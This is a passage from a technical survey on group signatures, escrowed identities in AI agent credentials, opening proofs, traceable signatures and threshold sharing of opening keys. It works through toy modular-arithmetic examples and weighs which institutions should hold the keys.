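| Game | What the attacker has | How the attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | The issuer's key, members' signing keys, and openings of other signatures | It guesses which of two members signed, noticeably more often than half the time |
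| Traceability | The opening key and the keys of members it controls, but not the issuer's key | It makes a valid signature that an honest opener cannot attribute to anyone with a proof that Judge accepts |
| Non-frameability | The issuer's key, the opening key and the keys of members it controls | It makes a valid signature and a proof that Judge accepts, naming a member whose keys it never obtained and who never signed that message |

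A scheme is non-frameable if every realistic attacker has only a negligible chance of winning the last game.

*Fully Anonymous Group Signatures Without Random Oracles* (Groth, 2007) assigns enrolling members to an issuer and tracing them to an opener, and neither can do the other's job. An issuer that wants to sell its customers' buying habits therefore can't tell who placed an order, and neither can hackers who steal its key. Someone who steals the opening key can unmask every signer but can't enroll imaginary companies. If one body held both keys, a single break-in would allow both. A corrupt issuer can still enroll members who don't exist and sign as them, which is why the attacker in the traceability game does not get the issuer's key.

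Separating the two bodies also raises a problem that the 2004 definitions miss. In *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures*, Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025) study the case where the issuer and the opener share no trusted membership register. They construct a scheme that satisfies definitions in the style of the dynamic model but lets a corrupt opener make valid signatures that belong to no enrolled member, even though the issuer is honest. No innocent company takes the blame, but a shop could ship $8,000 of licenses to a customer that never enrolled. They add three requirements: a valid signature must depend on a certificate that the issuer granted, making one must require the matching member's key, and no accepted opening may name someone the issuer never admitted. None of the three follows from the others, so a designer has to check each separately.

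Delerablée and Pointcheval point out that the dynamic model also has no procedure for removing a member, which an issuer would want to do after a fraud. In BBS, a revocation authority can publish the expelled member's key, and shops and the remaining members use it to compute updated keys. Every shop has to receive the published key at the same moment, because anyone who has read it can sign as the expelled member at a shop that has not yet updated.

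### A name without a proof

In BBS as published, Open outputs A but no proof. Suppose the opener decrypts the disputed order and finds the trading company, but tells the court that the customer was a furniture importer, perhaps because someone bribed it or a clerk misread the table. The importer cannot refute the accusation, because only the opener can tell whether the encrypted block contains the importer's value or the trading company's. That same secrecy keeps honest customers anonymous. The opener could also falsely claim that the signature will not open. Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi acknowledged both possibilities, since their games cover a stolen opening key but not a lying manager.

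They proposed that the opener output the name with a proof that anyone could check by running Judge. For ElGamal the proof is short. If the pair (8, 16) encrypts 9, the mask must have been 12, because 9 × 12 equals 16 modulo 23. The opener therefore has to show that raising 2 to a secret exponent gives its public key, 13, and that raising 8 to the same exponent gives 12.

It draws a random number, say 4, and publishes 2^4 = 16 and 8^4 = 4,096, which leaves 2. A hash of all the values supplies a challenge, say 3. The opener answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25, which reduces to 3 because the powers repeat every eleven steps. Anyone can now make two checks:

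- 2^3 = 8 should equal 16 × 13^3, which leaves 8.
- 8^3 = 512, which leaves 6, should equal 2 × 12^3, which also leaves 6.

Both checks succeed, and the key 7 stays secret. If the opener had falsely accused a member with the identity 4, the mask would have had to be 4. The second check would then compare 6 with 2 × 4^3 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13, so the check would fail. A lying opener could still pass by guessing the challenge in advance, but the chance of that is one in eleven here and negligible at the sizes used in practice.

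This shows that the signature contains a particular number, but the issuer might have filed that number under the wrong company. Delerablée and Pointcheval address this at enrollment by having the company choose an extra secret y and send the issuer only a disguised form of it. The issuer replies with A, and the company signs A with its personal key as a receipt. The issuer then releases x, which completes the company's signing key. The issuer never learns y, so it can't sign as the company, and no company gets a working key without first signing a receipt. Boneh and colleagues had suggested a similar extra secret as an extension to BBS.

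With such a scheme, the court in the license case can check three things for itself:

- The group signature is valid for the exact text of the order.
- The encrypted value inside the signature is A.
- The trading company signed A with its personal key when it enrolled.

It does not have to trust the opener or the issuer about any of them. It does have to trust the certification authority that linked the personal key to the company's name, and Delerablée and Pointcheval assume this authority is completely honest. A corrupt authority could certify a key in the importer's name, enroll with it and order whatever it liked. The proof also doesn't protect against an opener that unmasks people in secret. That problem calls for public logs of openings and schemes that limit which messages an opener can open.

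### Confessions for hire

Non-frameability protects a member who did not sign from unwanted blame, but Sakai and colleagues noticed that it does not cover a member who accepts the blame willingly. They found that in the fuller version of Groth's scheme, any member could forge a proof of having made someone else's signature. The opening proof in that scheme is a value that the signer's own key can produce, and Judge never checks whether the same value is inside the encrypted block. A losing bidder in an anonymous auction could use this to claim the winning bid. Sakai and colleagues also describe "proxy confession," in which the real signer uses payment or threats to get another member to take responsibility. The license thief could hire a bankrupt firm to confess, and the shop would win a judgment against a company with no money.

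To fix this, they add a requirement called *opening soundness*, which means that nobody can produce accepted proofs naming two different members for the same signature. Groth's scheme meets it if the opener adds two values to each proof, and the general construction of Bellare, Shi and Zhang meets it without changes.

A scheme by Furukawa and Imai failed because its opening proof shows that the opener knows some exponent that yields the name, but doesn't tie that exponent to the opener's public key. In the toy example, without the check on 13, the opener could use the exponent 8 instead of 7, get a mask of 4, and falsely "prove" that the customer was member 4. In the real scheme, the opener would need the help of two corrupt members. By 2025, Quispe and colleagues were listing opening soundness alongside anonymity, traceability and non-frameability.

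A designer who wants these properties in working software has few options. Chator and colleagues report that BBS and a 2016 scheme have efficient public implementations but meet only relaxed definitions. A 2018 scheme by Derler and Slamanig meets the full dynamic definitions at a practical speed, but Chator and colleagues found no readily available public implementation of it.

### Why a ring signature would not help the shop

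To make a ring signature, the thief's agent could collect the public keys of 99 other companies, without asking them, and sign so that any of the hundred might have placed the order. When nobody pays the bill, the shop has a hundred suspects. Because there is no opener, a court can't order anyone to narrow the list. Seizing the companies' secret keys wouldn't help either, since the usual definition of anonymity for ring signatures requires the signer to stay hidden even from someone who has those keys. Chator and colleagues note that Rivest, Shamir and Tauman proposed ring signatures for leaking secrets from inside an organization, where an opener would defeat the purpose.

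Some variants give up part of this protection. A repudiable ring signature lets a member prove that it did not sign. The shop could identify the thief if the other 99 members all did so, but it would need the cooperation of companies that never agreed to take part. A traceable ring signature reveals anyone who breaks a fixed rule, such as a ban on voting twice, but this would not expose the license thief, who placed only one order.

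## Enrolling a principal and putting an escrowed identity in the agent's credential

An opener can recover only the identity that was sealed at enrolment, so the name a court gets in the license fraud depends on how the trading company enrolled months earlier. Enrolment has five steps, and skipping each one causes a different failure.

1. The issuer verifies the principal. It checks the company's registration papers and confirms that the person enrolling may act for the company. Without this check, a thief can enroll a company that doesn't exist. The cryptography then works perfectly and gives the court an invented name.
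2. The agent creates a key pair where it runs and sends out only the public key. If the issuer made the keys instead, it could sign orders as any agent, and a guilty company could plausibly blame the issuer.
3. The issuer signs a credential that ties the agent's key to the verified principal. Without it, a shop can't tell an enrolled agent from one whose key a thief made up a minute ago.
4. The agent encrypts the principal's identity under the opener's public key. Without this step the credential is simply anonymous, and the shop has nobody to sue.
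5. The agent proves that the encrypted block contains the verified identity and that the opener's key unlocks it. Without the proof, the thief could seal the name of an innocent furniture importer, and the court would pursue the importer.

The agent can encrypt and prove once, at enrolment, or do both again every time it places an order.

In the Chinese system that He and colleagues describe, the Ministry of Public Security verifies individuals with a facial check and a test that a live person is present, and a state registry of organizations verifies companies. He and colleagues concede that checking each person only once weakens the defense against straw principals, since someone who passes the check can link many agents. The system also replaces the sealed block with records at two agencies, so a service has no proof of contents to check, and a court has to trust that the agencies recorded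 the link correctly.

### Proving what an encrypted block contains

*Verifiable encryption* lets someone encrypt a message and prove a fact about it to a person who cannot decrypt it. Camenisch and Shoup (2003), in *Practical Verifiable Encryption and Decryption of Discrete Logarithms*, built an efficient version for messages that are exponents. In the toy example from the opening, arithmetic is modulo 23 and the generator is 2. If the trading company's secret is 5, its public value is 9, because 2^5 = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. The company can encrypt the 5 and prove that the encrypted block contains the exponent that turns 2 into 9, without revealing the exponent.

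An agent that showed every shop the same identifying number would be easy to track. In a credential system, the agent therefore hides the number in a *commitment*, a value that fixes the number but includes fresh randomness, so it looks different each time. The agent proves that the committed number identifies its principal and that the encrypted block contains what is needed to open the commitment. The number should be something like a registration number rather than the principal's secret key, because a single opening would reveal the key and let the opener sign as the principal.

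Earlier methods mostly relied on "cut and choose," in which the checker tests a random selection of the prover's work. With these methods, the shop would have had to keep the whole exchange as its sealed record. Camenisch and Shoup's method produces a short encrypted block with a separate proof, which suits a shop that stores thousands of orders. With 2003 key sizes, encrypting took about 3,000 squarings of 2,048-bit numbers, and the proof took the agent about as much work.

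The opener can also prove that it decrypted the block correctly. Its proof takes five or six times as much work, but an opener has few cases. It can also prove just whether a particular company placed the order. If that company didn't, the court learns nothing more about the real buyer. This would suit a court that already has a suspect, though an investigator allowed to ask without limit could go through the whole customer list.

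### Credentials with optional anonymity revocation

*An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) described a complete system in which a user could show one credential any number of times without the uses being linkable. Each user has one master secret. At enrolment, the user gives a certification authority the matching public value, such as the 9 above, and the authority files it with the user's name. The user can then obtain credentials from other organizations under separate pseudonyms, all built on the same master secret.

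Suppose a trade association that knows the company only by a pseudonym gives it a credential for paying its bills on time. When the agent shows this credential to a shop, it makes a new encryption of the 9 and proves that the encrypted value and the credential come from the same master secret. The shop then knows that opening the encryption will identify the company that the authority verified, even though the association never learned the company's name.

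A *local* opening reveals the company's pseudonym to the association, which can then expel the company without learning who it is. A *global* opening recovers the 9, which the authority matches to a legal name. The agent and the shop decide for each transaction whether to allow either kind of opening, and the agent can insist on unconditional anonymity. A shop might accept unconditional anonymity for a price check but refuse it for an order on credit.

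Camenisch and Lysyanskaya also tried to stop users from lending credentials. In their "all-or-nothing" option, organizations publish each user's other secrets in encrypted form, and the user's master secret decrypts them. A user who lends the master secret therefore hands over all their credentials. This deterrent makes sense for people but fits agents badly, because a company may legitimately need to give its master secret to the hosting firm that runs its agent.

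### Attaching a condition to the encrypted block

When the agent encrypts the identity, it can attach a *label*, readable text stating when the opener may decrypt it. In Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's system, the agent and the shop agree on this text, for example "open only on a court order concerning an unpaid bill." A hash function turns the text into a number that goes into the encrypted block.

In the toy opening, the opener's secret was 7, and the agent used the random number 3 to encrypt the identity 9 as the pair (8, 16). The labeled version adds two numbers to the pair.

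1. The opener picks four more secret numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 2. Using the generator 2 and a second base, 3, it publishes 2^1 × 3^2 = 18 and 2^3 × 3^2 = 72, which leaves 3.
2. Suppose the condition hashes to 5. The agent computes 3^3 = 27, which leaves 4, and a check value, (18 × 3^5)^3, which leaves 18. The shop receives (8, 4, 16, 18).
3. Before opening, the opener recomputes the check value from its secrets: 8^(1 + 3×5) × 4^(2 + 2×5) leaves 18, so the condition is the one that the agent agreed to.
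4. If the shop had replaced the condition with "open on any late payment," and that text hashed to 6, the opener would get 8^19 × 4^14, which leaves 3. Since 3 is not 18, an honest opener would refuse.
5. To recover the identity, the opener divides 16 by 8^7, which leaves 12, and gets 9.

The final step doesn't use the condition, so an opener that skips the check gets the same 9 whether or not a court has ruled. The label therefore protects the company from a shop that tries to deceive an honest opener, but not from a dishonest opener. Even an honest opener has to judge whether the court order is genuine, because the scheme's equations can't verify it.

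In the real system, the hash also covers the other parts of the block, so nobody can disguise a block as a new one and submit it in an invented dispute. Camenisch and Shoup use labels in the same way, perhaps with an expiration date. They acknowledge that proofs of correct decryption would not stop a trustee from giving secrets to an unauthorized party, and note that sharing the decryption among several parties would reduce the trust placed in any one of them.

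### Sealing once or sealing every time

If the issuer keeps one sealed record per company, each order must carry a pointer that leads the opener to that record. The simplest pointer is a fixed label, such as an agent's identifier, but services can use it to track the agent. Hiding the pointer differently in each order would amount to sealing a fresh copy each time.

| | One record, found through a fixed label | A fresh sealed copy in every use |
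|---|---|---|
| Storage | One block per company, plus the label in each order | One block in every stored order |
| What services can link | Every use that carries the same label | Nothing through the credential |
| What one opening reveals | The name behind everything filed under the label | The name behind one use |

Storage is a minor concern with today's cryptography. If each of the four numbers in a labeled block takes 256 bits, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day produces 128 kilobytes of sealed copies, not counting the proofs. The privacy difference is larger. In the Chinese system, all of a principal's agents share the same hidden reference number. He and colleagues acknowledge that the registry can therefore group them into one profile even without knowing the principal's name.

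Fresh copies hide the links between orders, which an investigator may need. Suppose a thief took $80 from each of a hundred shops, and a court opens one of those orders. The court learns which company was behind it, but the other 99 orders look like anyone else's. To find them, the court would have to open every order at every shop, including those of a million honest customers.

### Tracing one member without opening everyone's records

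*Traceable signatures*, which are group signatures with an extra tag, solve this problem. Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung introduced them in *Traceable Signatures* (2004). When a member joins, the group manager gives it a tracing number and keeps a copy. The member includes in each signature a fresh random value and that value raised to the power of the tracing number.

Suppose the trading company's tracing number is 4. One of its signatures might contain 8 and 2, where 2 is the remainder when 8^4 is divided by 23. The next might contain 9 and 6, the remainder for 9^4. With numbers of realistic size, nobody without the tracing number can tell that the pairs (8, 2) and (9, 6) come from the same member. Once the manager releases the 4, anyone can raise the first value of a pair to the fourth power and compare the remainder with the second value. A pair such as (8, 13), from a member whose tracing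 number is 6, fails the test and reveals nothing else about that member.

After one opening, the manager could give the tracing number to all hundred shops. Each shop would search its own records, and the $80 thefts would add up to a single $8,000 case without anyone having to collect the orders in one place. The tracing number wouldn't let the shops sign as the company, because signing requires another secret that the manager never learns. With that secret, the company can also claim one of its own signatures, for example to prove it made a disputed payment, without exposing the rest.

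| | Opening one act | Tracing one member |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A disputed signature | A member whom the authority has already identified |
| What the authority releases | The name of the signer | A number that recognizes the member's signatures |
| Effect on the member | One act loses its anonymity | Past and future acts all become recognizable |
| Effect on other members | None | None |

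Tracing is much harsher on the company than opening one order. A shop that receives the tracing number because of one unpaid bill can recognize the company's lawful orders for as long as the company keeps the same credential. A court should therefore need a stronger reason to release a tracing number than to open one order. In the original design, a single manager also knows every member's tracing number from the day they join, so a corrupt manager could trace anyone without opening a signature.

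*Traceable Signatures from Lattices* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a later model, by Blazy and Pointcheval, that gives the tracing power to a separate opening authority. It also cites work suggesting that traceable signatures can't match the strongest anonymity of ordinary group signatures, which holds even if a member's key is stolen. If an agent used traceable signatures, a stolen key would probably expose its earlier orders.

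### Lacan

*Lacan* (Takada, Yoshinaka et al., 2026) uses traceable signatures to make anonymous internet users accountable. It is a general network protocol, and an agent could use it as a person would. The sender routes messages through at least three relays so that the receiver doesn't learn where they came from. At the start of a session, the sender signs the session's key and the time with a traceable signature. The receiver checks that signature and then accepts messages without further signatures.

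Each receiver publishes a "contract," a rule that a computer can apply to a message, such as a ban on certain words. If a message breaks the rule, the receiver reports it to a trusted *verifier*, which does the following:

1. It checks that the message broke the rule in force when the session began, and that the encrypted message really decrypts to the reported text.
2. It asks the relays, starting with the one nearest the receiver, to prove who handed them the session, and so reconstructs the route back to the sender.
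3. It asks each relay whether it forwarded the disputed message, and requires a majority to say yes.
4. It opens the signature and gives the receiver the sender's identity and tracing number.

The receiver can then refuse the sender's later sessions. Because the relays serve as witnesses, one signature per session is enough to prove who sent a particular message.

Most of the computing happens when a session begins. In tests with a 3,072-bit RSA key, setting up a session took the sender and the receiver around 100 million processor cycles each, or about a twentieth of a second at two billion cycles per second. Each later message took around 10,000 cycles per machine. Relays also have to store short fingerprints of the traffic they forward, which take up 3.6 terabytes a day at 5.4 gigabits per second.

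The evidence depends on most relays on a route being honest, and anyone who can watch both ends, such as a national surveillance agency, can break the anonymity. The verifier can also unmask anyone. Takada and colleagues sketch a version in which a majority of several verifiers must cooperate, but this version replaces the traceable signatures with group signatures. They don't explain how a receiver would then recognize the sender's later sessions.

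Lacan's rules would also miss the license fraud, because the order itself looked normal and the offense was the failure to pay two weeks later. Takada and colleagues suggest letting the verifiers judge such cases themselves, but concede that this would make it harder to hold receivers responsible for false reports.

### How long the seal has to last

The seal on an identity has to last as long as anyone might keep a copy and care whose name is inside. An attacker who learns to decrypt sealed identities in 2040 can unmask every 2026 order that somebody kept. Changing the opening key doesn't protect those orders, because the shops already hold blocks encrypted under the old one. Signatures don't carry the same risk, since learning to forge them in 2040 doesn't let an attacker go back and place an order in 2026.

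This favors sealing the company's name once. If one registry holds the only sealed record, it can delete the record or encrypt it again with a better method. If each use instead contains a freshly sealed copy, the agent might leave 365,000 sealed identities a year with its 20 shops, and nobody can recall them. Fresh copies hide the agent's habits best today but give a future attacker the most material, so they make rules requiring shops to delete old records more important.

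A large quantum computer would break the encryption in both of Camenisch's systems and in the original traceable signatures. It could also compute the tracing number from the two values in any traceable signature and then link all of the signing member's stored acts, without using the opener's key. Lacan's tests also used this type of signature.

Tran and colleagues built a traceable signature that they prove secure against quantum attackers and describe as the first with complete protection of this kind. A member makes the tag for each signature by multiplying their tracing key by a fresh table of random numbers and adding small random errors. Someone with the tracing key can subtract the product and see whether only small errors remain. The tag looks random to everyone else. An earlier attempt put the same tag in all of a member's signatures, so anyone could link them.

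Lattices are the most developed basis for quantum-resistant group signatures, and Tran and colleagues put the best lattice-based signatures at a few hundred kilobytes each for a group of about a million members. An approach based on error-correcting codes needs about half a megabyte per signature for about a billion members. At 300 kilobytes per signature, an agent that signs 1,000 calls a day would produce 300 megabytes of signatures, about a thousand times as much as with the BBS scheme. Signing only the agent's 30 daily orders would cut that to 9 megabytes, which is manageable. Chator and colleagues say that no quantum-resistant scheme yet combines small signatures with fast checking.

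Anonymous credentials with an encrypted identity need mostly the same parts as a group signature: a certificate, the encrypted identity and a proof connecting them, so their quantum-resistant versions are likely to be large too. A designer could make the encryption quantum-resistant first, since forgery becomes a danger only once an attacker has a capable quantum computer. But the agent would then have to prove that the identity encrypted under the new scheme matches a credential issued under the old one, which may take a lot of computation.

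In 2022, the cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, an encryption method designed to resist quantum attacks. If shops had been storing customers' identities encrypted with SIKE, anyone with copies of the records could have begun unmasking the customers. Shops would therefore still need to delete old records after switching to quantum-resistant encryption.

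## Choosing who holds the opening keys

A complete opening key unlocks every sealed record. A designer therefore wants key holders who gain little from an improper opening, can resist pressure, and will still exist when a court needs them, but no candidate does well on all three criteria.

### The candidates

| Candidate | What it could gain from abuse | Who can compel it | What happens if it closes |
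|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Little directly, though a judge may want to please the government | Higher courts and the legislature, or the government where courts are weak | Another court normally inherits its files |
| Police | Leads that they don't have to justify to a judge | Ministers, prosecutors and courts | A successor force takes over |
| Regulator | Evidence for its own cases against companies | Its ministry, the legislature and courts | A merger may give its share to another agency |
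| Issuer | Its customers' buying habits, which it could sell | Courts and police where it operates, and its owners | A buyer may get the share along with the customer list |
| Platform | The names of its rivals' customers and of its own critics | The same bodies, plus its largest business customers | The same as for an issuer |
| Civil-society body | Little money, but information about political opponents | Courts, and informally its donors | Perhaps nobody has a duty to take over |
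| Commercial trustee | Bribes, and favor with its biggest clients | Courts, and clients who can leave | A contract can name a successor, if the successor still exists |

A court that holds a key share usually also issues the order that triggers the opening. A judge who signs a bad order could then help carry it out, so the court's share protects mainly against forged orders. The issuer has a worse conflict, because it already has the register that turns a recovered number into a name. Krenn and colleagues show that if the issuer is corrupt, the usual guarantee, even with an honest opener, is only that every valid signature opens to somebody, who may never have properly joined.

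*SELDOM* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2024) proposes an anonymity network based on Tor in which police can ask a consortium to identify a user. The consortium would consist of judicial representatives from the participating governments, privacy advocates, and companies known for resisting government demands, such as Mozilla and Apple. The judicial representatives can assess whether a request is lawful, the advocates can block one aimed at a whistleblower, and the large companies can withstand political pressure that a small charity might not. *Frontdoors, Not Backdoors* (Mishra, Chevalley and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides the de-anonymization process for national digital identities among law enforcement, a judicial body and a privacy organization. Both designs rely on the participants wanting different things, which seems more promising than looking for one body that everybody trusts.

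A simple threshold can let one group open records without the others. If three of five key holders are courts and any three can open a record, the courts can do so without the privacy advocates. Wagner and colleagues do not specify a voting rule but mention a majority within each group as one possibility. Cryptography can enforce a rule like that. The designer splits the key into parts that add up to the whole, gives one part to each group, and splits each part again among the group's members. Every group must then take part in an opening, so any group can block one.

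### Splitting a key of 7

The standard way to split a key is *secret sharing*, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. *Fully Distributed Group Signatures*, by Gennaro, Goldfeder and Ithurburn, uses it to remove the single trusted manager from a group signature. For a threshold of two, the method hides the key on a straight line, which takes two points to determine. A threshold of three needs a parabola, and higher thresholds need more complicated curves.

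The opening key in the toy example was 7. The shares use arithmetic modulo 11, because the powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat every eleven steps. Suppose a dealer picks the random slope 3, which gives the line

f(z) = 7 + 3z

Holder 1 gets f(1) = 10. Holder 2 gets 2, the remainder when f(2) = 13 is divided by 11, and holder 3 gets 5, the remainder when f(3) = 16 is divided by 11. Holder 1 knows one point on the line, but for every possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one line with that key passes through the point, so the share alone gives no information about the key.

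The holders could combine two shares to rebuild the key, 7, but whoever did the calculation could then open every other record too. *Threshold decryption* avoids this. Suppose a court requires the disputed order, whose sealed block is (8, 16), to be opened, and holders 1 and 3 agree to help.

1. Holder 1 raises 8 to the power of its share. 8^10 leaves 3 modulo 23. Holder 3 computes 8^5, which leaves 16. They send the court only these partial results, 3 and 16.
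2. The court works out a weight for each holder from the holders' numbers. Holder 1's weight is 3/(3 − 1), which is 7 modulo 11, because 2 × 7 = 14 leaves 3. Holder 3's weight is 1/(1 − 3), which is 5, because −2 × 5 = −10 leaves 1.
3. The court raises each partial result to its weight and multiplies. 3^7 leaves 2, 16^5 leaves 6, and 2 × 6 = 12. This is the mask that the agent used.
4. Dividing 16 by 12 modulo 23 gives 9, the trading company's identity.

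The weights work because 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which is 7 modulo 11. That sum takes place in the exponent, so nobody sees the resulting 7. Holders 1 and 2 could have done the same with weights of 2 and 10.

If holder 1 dishonestly sent 4 instead of 3, the calculation would give 8, and the court would pursue the wrong company. Each holder should therefore prove that it used its real share, with the same kind of proof that a single opener gives for a whole key.

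In Wagner and colleagues' design, the holders send their last partial results only to the police force that made the request, so the holders never learn the name. An opening with 75 holders, each using one processor core, took 32.8 seconds, not counting network delays. Wagner and colleagues expect the human deliberation to take hours or days.

### Sharing the issuer's job as well

Holders can share the work of opening a BBS signature in much the same way, because the opener removes the mask by raising parts of the signature to secret powers. Gennaro and colleagues credit earlier work with this step and focus on dividing the issuer's job, which is harder. The issuer computes A = g₁^(1/(γ + x)), and shares of γ don't easily convert into shares of 1/(γ + x).

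In their solution, the issuers create a random number ρ that none of them knows. They publish g₁^ρ and give the new member the pieces of the product ρ(γ + x), which is safe to reveal because ρ hides γ. The member divides the exponent of g₁^ρ by the product, which cancels ρ and leaves A. No single issuer can then enroll an imaginary company or expel a real one. The protocol is secure even if most of the issuers are corrupt, but a corrupt issuer that takes part can still make an enrollment fail.

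Camenisch, Drijvers, Lehmann, Neven and Towa published another scheme in 2020 that lets one threshold of issuers enroll members and a separate threshold of openers identify them. *Mutual Accountability Layer* (Daza, Haque and colleagues, 2021) calls it highly efficient and extends it. A signature in the 2020 scheme consists of two group elements (points on an elliptic curve) and three field elements (ordinary numbers of fixed size). At 256 bits per value, it takes up 160 bytes, compared with 288 for BBS. A simpler variant requires every issuer to take part in each enrolment but keeps the threshold for opening.

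The signature is so short partly because it contains no encrypted identity. When a company joins, the openers receive shares of a value used to recognize its signatures. To open a signature, enough openers combine their shares to test it against one registered member after another until they find a match. The work grows in proportion to the number of members. If each test took a millisecond, testing a million members would take about 17 minutes, and opening all hundred of the $80 thefts could take more than a day. Opening a signature in BBS takes one decryption and one table lookup, regardless of the group's size. The 2020 scheme makes sense if agents sign thousands of times for every signature that a court wants opened.

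### How many holders must agree

The threshold must be high enough that a few corrupt holders cannot unmask anyone, but low enough that one office with a broken server cannot stop a lawful opening. Suppose that each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 10% chance of being unavailable when a valid order arrives, and that these events are independent. If two of three holders are required, the chance that at least two are compromised is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.73%.

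| Holders required | Chance that enough are compromised to open a record | Chance that a lawful opening fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 27% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 9 of 9 | Practically zero | 61% |

Requiring three of five key holders is better than requiring two of three on both measures, but somebody has to recruit, pay and audit two more organizations. He et al. count this among the drawbacks of a threshold system, since many institutions would have to manage, replace and recover keys at national scale.

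The last row resembles PrivaTegrity, Chaum's design for anonymous messaging, which Ford (2016) discusses in *Backdoors, Trusted Servers, and Deanonymization*. Chaum's 1985 scheme had no opener, but PrivaTegrity would have used nine servers in different countries, all of which would have had to cooperate to identify a user who did something "generally recognized as evil." The servers would also have carried the messages, so they would probably have been online far more than 90% of the time. But any one operator could still prevent a court from identifying a user by refusing to help, and operators from nine countries may seldom agree on what is evil.

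Wagner and colleagues suggest that a consortium could require more members to decrypt an identity than to approve the request, with outvoted members still helping to decrypt. A thief would then need to steal more key shares, but a single dissenter still couldn't veto a request. The scheme relies on outvoted members cooperating, and a privacy organization might refuse to help unmask someone it had just voted to protect.

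### When one government can compel them all

The percentages in the table depend on the holders failing independently. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a government will force every holder to cooperate with an improper opening. The risk then rises from 0.73% to 2.7% under two of three, and from 0.12% to 2.1% under three of five. Even under nine of nine it is 2%, because extra holders add almost no protection against a government that can force them all.

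Clipper's two escrow agents were both federal agencies, and the two agencies in China's system also belong to one state. He et al. acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies defeats the purpose of splitting control between them, but point out that a cryptographic threshold has the same weakness if all its holders are in one jurisdiction. They expect that governments would appoint the holders in practice, so the holders' independence would depend on institutions rather than mathematics. They still concede that a threshold scheme resists abuse better than their own.

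Spreading the holders across countries helps only if no country has too many. If opening a record takes three of five holders, a government with power over three can open any record and block any opening. With power over two, it can do neither. The blockchain Concordium requires two of three, so power over two holders is enough to do both. The same risk applies to suppliers. If all five holders keep their shares with one cloud company, a thief who breaks into that company could take every share.

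Being based abroad may not protect a key holder from pressure by a country where it does business. Ford asks who would choose and pay PrivaTegrity's nine operators, and what they would do if a state threatened to block their service unless they unmasked people whom it called terrorists and the rest of the world called dissidents. This risk weakens Wagner and colleagues' case for including large companies. Apple can afford a long court fight, but it also has sales to lose in most of the countries that might start one. A small organization that operates in only one country may be harder for foreign governments to threaten.

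### Creating, refreshing and replacing shares

A dealer who creates the key and hands out the shares knows the whole key and could keep a copy. The holders can avoid this by each acting as dealer for part of the key. In the toy example, holder 1 might pick the line 2 + 5z, holder 2 the line 4 + z, and holder 3 the line 1 + 8z. These add up to 7 + 14z, which is 7 + 3z modulo 11. Each holder sends every other holder one point on its line, then adds the points it receives to its own. Holder 1 gets 7 + 5 + 9 = 21, which is 10 modulo 11, the same share as before. Nobody has seen the key, 7, but everybody can compute the public key by multiplying 2^2, 2^4 and 2^1, which gives 128, or 13 modulo 23.

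Gennaro and colleagues use this method for the issuing key. The holders first commit to their contributions, so none can choose its own after seeing the others. They also publish values that let each recipient check its points. If anyone reports a bad point, the protocol stops, because it doesn't assume an honest majority that could settle who is lying.

Shares also need to change over time, or a thief could steal one this year and another in five years. To refresh them, the holders jointly create a random line that passes through zero, such as 4z, and add its points to their shares. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 3, 10 and 6, but the key is still 7. A thief who combined holder 1's old share with holder 3's new one would get 7 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100, which is 1 modulo 11, not the key. Refreshing protects the key only if the holders erase their old shares.

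Refreshing leaves old orders as easy to open as before. To put them out of reach, the holders have to switch to a new key and destroy their shares of the old one. Wagner and colleagues propose renewing the keys on a schedule so that honest members can prevent anyone from opening records beyond their retention period. If opening requires three of five shares, only three holders need to destroy theirs, since the other two can't open anything.

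Suppose holder 2 is a charity that runs out of money. Holders 1 and 3 can create a share for a replacement, holder 4, without rebuilding the key. The new share should be f(4) = 19, which leaves 8 when divided by 11. Using weights of 5 and 7, holder 1 contributes 5 × 10 = 50, which leaves 6, and holder 3 contributes 7 × 5 = 35, which leaves 2. If they sent these numbers directly, holder 4 could work out both shares. They therefore agree on a random number, say 4, which holder 1 adds and holder 3 subtracts. Holder 1 sends 6 + 4 = 10, and holder 3 sends 2 − 4 = −2, which leaves 9. Holder 4 adds 10 and 9 to get 19, which leaves 8.

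The charity's old share still works until the others refresh theirs. If a liquidator sold it to holder 3 before then, holder 3 could open every record alone. If a second holder closed before the others replaced the first, nobody could open the sealed identities again. Wagner and colleagues want a mostly fixed membership, with changes planned to coincide with key renewals, but a holder may go bankrupt between renewals. Contracts should therefore require key holders to hand over or destroy their shares before they close, with a replacement already chosen.

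### Collusion that leaves no trace

Holders 1 and 3 can also run the whole calculation in private with just a copy of the sealed block, without holder 2, the shop or the trading company noticing. They could also combine their shares to recover the 7, after which each could open records alone. Ford compares split trust to a safe with two locks, which stops one dishonest employee but not two who conspire.

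He and colleagues see an advantage in dividing the information between agencies instead of dividing a key. A government that compels two agencies leaves a procedural record at both, whereas colluding key holders may leave none. But a record deters abuse only if someone outside the agencies can read it, and a secret order may produce paperwork that only the agencies see. Two officials who collude privately might not produce any.

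A stronger defense is to make every opening depend on somebody outside the group. In Wagner and colleagues' network, the last relay that handled the suspicious traffic encrypts the link between its traffic record and the user's sealed identity, and decrypts it only after receiving proof that the consortium recorded and approved the request. Even if the entire consortium colludes, it needs the relay operator's help, so at least one outsider knows about each opening. The protection fails if the operator colludes too, and the operator can also block a lawful request by losing the key.

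Mishra and colleagues give the outside role to the privacy organization, which can detect misuse and block further use of the system even if the police and the judiciary collude. Daza and colleagues object that a manager can unmask users without their knowledge, so they separate the power to open from the power to monitor openings. A designer can then choose monitors without giving them any part in decryption.

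### A precedent from cars

Car makers faced a similar problem. Cars that warn each other about hazards have to sign their messages, or a prankster could broadcast false reports of emergency braking. But if each car used a single signing key, anyone with enough roadside receivers could track the driver. The Security Credential Management System, which Whyte, Weimerskirch, Kumar and Hehn described in 2013, gives each car a supply of short-lived certificates that look unrelated.

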